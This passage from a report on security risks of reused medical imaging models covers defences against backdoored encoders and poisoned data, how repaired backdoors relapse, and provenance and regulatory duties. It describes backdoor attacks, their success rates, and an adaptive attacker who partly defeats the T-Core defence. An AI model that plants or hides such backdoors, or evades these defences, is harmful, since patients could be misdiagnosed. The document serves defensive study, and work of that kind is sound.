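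In 212 of 225 tests, the first step selected no poisoned images. The table shows results for encoders poisoned by two attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE. The everyday-object task had 5,000 training images and the traffic-sign task about 39,000. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate. The "filter only" column shows results from applying the channel filter and then training on data known to be clean.

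| Attack and new task | No defence | Distillation | Filter only | Full T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, everyday objects | 76.6%, 98.5% | 54.5%, 3.5% | 76.3%, 0.9% | 55.2%, 4.3% |
| BadEncoder, traffic signs | 80.8%, 99.6% | 69.3%, 1.6% | 90.1%, 0.4% | 90.9%, 3.9% |
| DRUPE, everyday objects | 71.9%, 97.7% | 53.6%, 3.5% | 72.1%, 2.0% | 54.5%, 6.3% |
| DRUPE, traffic signs | 76.4%, 98.1% | 61.8%, 0.5% | 90.8%, 0.02% | 93.3%, 4.5% |

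The T-Core defense brought the attack success rate below 10% whether the backdoor was in the encoder, the training set or both. When two attackers independently poisoned the encoder and the data with different triggers, T-Core largely suppressed both backdoors, although one still worked on 10.9% of images. Distillation was less reliable, leaving the attack success rate at 50% or more on a house-number task with an encoder backdoored with DRUPE.

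The undefended version trained only the head, whereas T-Core also retrained part of the encoder, so the gains in accuracy on traffic signs don't mean that removing a backdoor improves a model.

The everyday-object results are more relevant to a hospital with few images. Full T-Core lost 21 points of accuracy on the BadEncoder model, while the filter alone lost almost none. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to using only 90% of a small dataset, but leaving out 500 of 5,000 images seems unlikely to explain all of it. Choosing the wrong images early may matter more. Either way, a hospital that can vouch for its own labelled scans should use the filter alone.

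T-Core's success also depends on how much data it accepts before stopping. In one test with a faint blended trigger, raising the share of accepted data from 90% to 95% increased the number of poisoned images let in from 13 to 88, and the attack success rate from 5.9% to 79.4%. A hospital that doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so it has no direct way to choose the right stopping point.

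An attacker who knew how T-Core selects its first images could partly defeat it. The attack success rate was 5.7% when this attacker could change each pixel by 4 steps on a scale of 255, 21.5% with 12 steps and 92.5% with 16. Changes of 16 steps might be visible on a scan.

The method also worked on a vision transformer, where it kept attack success rates below 6% and lowered accuracy by at most four points. A full run on 50,000 small images took about 18 minutes and 5 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many hospitals could manage. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on medical images and left language models and CLIP-style models to future work.

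### Why a repaired model can relapse

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger doesn't work now, but the weights behind the backdoor may remain, and further training could reactivate them.

In the silent-unit example, a change in the earlier layers disabled the backdoor by lowering t, the measured match with the trigger, from 1 to 0.4. The attack success rate in a test would then be zero, but the harmful weight of −3 would remain. If the hospital later retrains the model for a new scanner and t rises to 0.8, the unit outputs 4 × 0.8 − 2 = 1.2. The score for a patient with fluid then falls from 2 to −1.6, which gives a probability of only 0.17. If the repair had reset the weight to 0.05, the probability would still be 0.89.

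Min and colleagues (2024) found that models repaired by existing methods quickly relearned a backdoor when further training included a very small number of poisoned examples, a problem they call superficial safety. A hospital that keeps buying data from the supplier of the original poisoned data could restore the backdoor without noticing. Repairs that replace the suspect weights should be safer than those that only block the trigger.

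### Choosing a method

The table compares the main options. "Usual training set" means the method needs no clean data beyond the labelled images the hospital would use anyway, but it assumes those images are clean.

| Method | Weakness addressed | Clean data needed | Accuracy cost | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | Everything in the source weights | Usual training set | Large with few images | Retina, chest X-ray and lymph-node tests of transferred attacks |
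| Small network from scratch | Everything in the source weights | Usual training set | Reportedly small on three tasks | Accuracy only |
| Renofeation | Adversarial examples made on the source model | Usual training set | 1.3 points on average, 6 at worst for ResNet-18 | None |
| ReMoS or SEAM | Adversarial examples made on the source model, and backdoors for ReMoS | Usual training set | About 1 to 6 points | None |
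| Robust pre-training | Direct adversarial attacks | Large set for the supplier | None on CIFAR-10 with ordinary fine-tuning | None directly comparable |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Direct adversarial attacks | Usual training set | 15 points on CIFAR-10 from an ordinary source model | One vision-language system |
| Domain assimilation | Direct adversarial attacks | Usual training set | Reportedly small | Four types of scan |
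| Fine-Pruning | Backdoors in units that clean images don't use | Small clean set | Depends on how much it removes | A related test on ECG pictures, where a prepared attacker won |
| Distillation | Backdoored encoder | Clean images | Up to 22 points | None |
| T-Core | Backdoored encoder, training set or both | None set aside in advance | From a large gain to a loss of 21 points | None |

None of these methods protects patients whose records trained the source model if the hospital keeps using that model's features. The model's supplier has to provide that protection, for example by using differential privacy during pre-training.

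Replacing a suspect encoder is usually better than repairing it when another developer offers one of similar quality. Repair makes more sense when only one good source model exists for a type of scan. The hospital can then also adapt a less accurate but independent model to the same data, and use it to check whether the repaired model still fails on inputs that the independent model handles correctly.

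## Provenance checks and legal duties for reused medical models

A hospital can replace or repair a compromised model only if it knows it has one. This depends on provenance, the record of where a model came from and how it has changed since. A good record includes who released the source model, which version the developer used, which datasets and parent models went into it, and whether the file has changed since its release. Software can verify whether the file has changed and, if it is signed, who released it. The datasets and parent models are only declared, so the accuracy of that list depends on whoever wrote it.

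### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest, which is 64 characters long for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing a single weight in a model produces an unrelated digest, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A hospital can therefore check that its download is identical to the publisher's file by computing the download's digest and comparing it with the one the publisher announced.

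If the digest is on the same web page as the model, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the digest too. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher keeps one key private, makes a matching key public, and computes

s = Sign(private key, H(file)).

Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(file), s), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) makes the same distinction between integrity and authenticity. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without permission, and authenticity also requires that the data came from a trusted source.

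Neither check detects tampering that happened before the publisher signed the file. Suppose an attacker poisons a laboratory's training images to plant a backdoor in its encoder, and the laboratory then hashes and signs the result. Every hospital that downloads the encoder will find that the digest matches and the signature is valid, even though the file contains the backdoor. The checks would detect an altered copy of a well-known model, but not a backdoor that a dishonest publisher added or that came from an honest publisher's poisoned data.

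| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest matches one obtained separately | The file is the one the digest describes | Who made the file, and how |
| Signature is valid | The holder of a particular key signed this file | Whether the key was stolen, and whether training was clean |
| Signed list of datasets and parent models | The signer made these claims | Whether the claims are true and complete |

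Hashes are also of limited use for tracing the models derived from a source model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, as does storing the same weights at lower precision. If a developer trained only a head, anyone with the finished model can hash the encoder's weights separately and still find a match. After full fine-tuning, the hash no longer identifies the source model, so someone has to record which one was used at the time of fine-tuning.

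The list of parent models should include the model whose weights the developer copied, as well as any model that served as a teacher in distillation or generated synthetic training data, because faults can pass on in those ways too.

### Malicious code and harmful weights

A model file can be dangerous even if the model works perfectly. Some file formats can store code alongside the model's weights, and the computer runs that code when it opens the file. One such format is Python's pickle, which many developers have used to share models. Malicious code in a pickle file could copy patient records or give an intruder access to the hospital's network.

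Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and the usual precautions work against it. Engineers can scan the file for suspicious instructions and open it on an isolated computer. They can also use a format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and simple descriptions and has no place for the code.

None of these precautions removes a backdoor in the weights. Converting a tampered encoder from pickle to safetensors drops any hidden instructions but copies the weights exactly, including the backdoor. A file scan that finds no malware therefore does not show how the model will respond to a trigger. A hospital still needs to check the file first, because the backdoor scanners described earlier have to load the model, which could run malicious code.

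### Incidents involving shared components

Medical devices have inherited serious flaws from shared software. The FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two groups of vulnerabilities in widely used third-party components that raised safety concerns for a broad range of devices. It also cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals and medical devices worldwide, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. These cases show how one faulty component can affect many manufacturers, but they involve conventional software rather than the weights of a trained model.

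The evidence on inherited model vulnerabilities in medicine comes from experiments and hypothetical scenarios, and Dong and colleagues found no reports of malicious adapters in circulation. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A wrong diagnosis caused by a trigger looks like any other model error, so a hospital would probably record it as one without investigating further. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can also hinder the detection of poisoning.

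### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets security requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device.

Such systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

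- data poisoning
- attacks that manipulate "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning)
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

This list covers almost every kind of inherited vulnerability. Because it includes pre-trained components, a manufacturer would struggle to deny responsibility for a backdoor that came with the encoder.

The duty in Article 15 is binding but leaves a lot to judgement. Measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but the article does not specify a test, an attack or an acceptable success rate. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Manufacturers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but that figure can't rule out a backdoor.

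#### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the application of Article 15 without changing its wording. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the high-risk duties for most medical devices that use AI would have begun on 2 August 2027. They now begin on 2 August 2028, so as of October 2026 Article 15 does not yet bind device manufacturers.

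| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can limit duties under the Act |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for bodies that already assess medical devices to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Article 15, begin for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

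A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The 2030 deadline limits this exemption for systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. The exemption could also discourage repairs, because replacing a doubtful encoder might count as a significant change and bring the whole device under the Act.

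The Omnibus also changed how the Act relates to other product laws. It moved machinery to a separate list, so machinery law will contain the AI requirements. It kept medical devices on the original list, where the Act and device law apply together. MedTech Europe had wanted a single route through device law and expressed the industry's disappointment in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Device manufacturers will still go through one assessment, because the body that assesses the device will also check the Act's requirements.

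The overlap between the Act and device law may shrink, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited where device law already provides equal or better protection. It can consider Article 15, but to limit the rule on pre-trained components, it would have to identify requirements in device law that protect patients at least as well, and the change could not lower the overall level of protection.

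In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that could go further. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. It was still a proposal in late September 2026, when Trevino wrote in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the opportunity to influence it would close that autumn. A manufacturer planning for 2028 therefore can't be certain that the current text of Article 15 will apply in full.

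### Binding duties and recommendations in the United States

American law already imposes cybersecurity duties for many medical devices, though it does not refer to pre-trained models as directly as Article 15 does. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so even a USB port can count. Whoever applies for permission to sell the device must meet these duties.

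The agency's February 2026 guidance explains how to meet them. It replaced a June 2025 version, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the revisions included changes to match a new quality-management rule. The guidance is not binding. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer can choose another approach that satisfies the law.

| Subject | Binding | Recommended |
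|---|---|---|
| Component list | Provide one that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software | Make it machine-readable, add support details for each component, and keep it available to users |
| Vulnerabilities found after sale | Submit a plan to monitor, identify and address them, including how to disclose them | Name the people responsible, and test security periodically |
| Updates | Release them on a justified regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks | Plan how to replace a third-party component if its support ends |
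| Suppliers | Have controls to ensure that they meet the manufacturer's requirements | Assess the security risks of all third-party software |
| Authenticity | Have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity | Verify that software and data come from a trusted source |

The component list required by law is formally called a software bill of materials (SBOM). FDA guidance recommends that it include the baseline fields from a 2021 document published through the US Department of Commerce, which identify each component by details such as supplier, name and version. The guidance also recommends stating whether the supplier still maintains the component and when support will end. Separately, the manufacturer should report known vulnerabilities in each component and assess the risk from each vulnerability.

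It is less clear whether a pre-trained encoder belongs on the list. The recommendations on component lists refer to software and don't mention model weights or training data. Elsewhere, the guidance cites a definition of software that includes "computer programs and data stored in hardware", and weights are data. One manufacturer could reasonably list the encoder on that basis, but another might list only the program that runs it, and a hospital couldn't learn from that list where the model came from.

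The FDA's guidance on modifications lets manufacturers submit much less documentation for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. These include a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity the same. Swapping in new weights could fit that description, yet the backdoor experiments show that two networks with identical architecture can differ greatly in security. The manufacturer must still supply a component list, and the agency will still consider any security concerns it knows about, but it would not know about a hidden backdoor.

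The FDA regards the likelihood of a cyberattack as impossible to calculate from past incidents, so its guidance recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a weakness. This approach suits model security well because nobody knows how many reused models are compromised. A manufacturer can still recognize that anyone can study a public encoder, or that its own system would accept an image with a trigger in it.

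### From a public encoder to a hospital update

In this invented example, a university publishes an encoder for chest X-rays. Version 1.0 is sound, but an attacker poisoned the training data for version 1.1. A manufacturer uses the encoder in two products. Hospital B fine-tunes one of them for its portable X-ray machines and shares the result with hospital D.

| System | Built from | Used by |
|---|---|---|
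| Lung product, release 3 | Encoder 1.0 | Hospital A |
| Lung product, release 4 | Encoder 1.1 | Hospital B |
| Rib fracture product, release 1 | Encoder 1.1 | Hospital C |
| Local model for portable X-rays | Lung product, release 4 | Hospitals B and D |

A researcher then discovers the backdoor. If the manufacturer recalls the lung product by name, it will disrupt hospital A needlessly and miss hospital C. If it follows the "built from" links forward from encoder 1.1, it will find its products at hospitals B and C. It still won't find hospital D, because only hospital B knows about the local model. Every organisation that adapts a model therefore has to record the parent model and pass on any warning.

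#### Who can inspect the model

The university has the encoder and its training data, so it is in the best position to find the poisoned images. The manufacturer has the weights of the encoder and the finished product, so it can scan them and adapt a second encoder to the same clinical data for comparison. A hospital that buys the product often receives only the program and its answers. It can check accuracy and add marks to test images, but it can't run a scanner that needs the model's weights or internal features.

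A contract could give the manufacturer more information. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. But the rule does not apply to suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A university that publishes a specialised X-ray encoder under such a licence would probably not have to make this agreement with the manufacturer, even though it knows more about the training data than anyone else.

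#### Who has to act

In the United States, the main legal duty falls on the manufacturer, which must release an update as soon as possible if the backdoor could cause uncontrolled risk. From August 2028, the EU's Article 15 will require the manufacturer to have measures to respond to and resolve the attack, unless its device is exempt. Device law has separate rules on reporting serious incidents. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) notes that the proposed reform would extend the reporting deadline for some of these incidents from 15 to 30 days, so other hospitals using the same encoder could wait longer for a warning.

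Section 524B does not cover the university, which has not applied to sell a device, or hospital B, unless it applies to sell its local model as one. In the EU, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider and take on the manufacturer's duties for the new version. The original manufacturer must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

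Replacing an encoder takes longer than correcting a few lines of code because the manufacturer has to choose another source model, adapt it and repeat the tests on clinical images. Until then, hospitals can switch the product off or have a clinician read every image without relying on it. A manufacturer that has already adapted a second encoder for comparison could recover much faster, which is a good reason to include one in the replacement plan that the FDA recommends.

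The systems found by following the links may or may not be affected. Full fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor from hospital B's local model, but the hospital should treat the model as compromised until tests with the known trigger suggest otherwise. It should repeat those tests after any later training.

#### Records that locate every affected system

No single record is enough to trace the backdoor from the university to a patient.

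| Record | Who keeps it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source model's publisher, version, digest and signature, with a stored copy of the file | Manufacturer | Identifies the exact encoder, even if the public copy disappears |
| Datasets, teacher models, prompts and adapters used | Everyone who trains or adapts the model | Finds faults that did not come through the source weights |
| Parent of each new model, and which weights changed | Everyone who adapts the model | Connects versions whose digests no longer match |
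| Digest and release number of each finished model | Manufacturer | Separates affected releases from sound ones |
| Where each release is installed, and when it was in use | Manufacturer and hospital | Shows whom to warn |
| Which model version analysed each patient's image | Hospital | Shows whose results a clinician should review |

The hospital's log of model versions is easy to overlook because it isn't needed to replace the model. Without it, though, hospital B couldn't tell which patients' X-rays the compromised release had analyzed. It would have to review every X-ray from the period or accept that some missed diagnoses might remain in the records.
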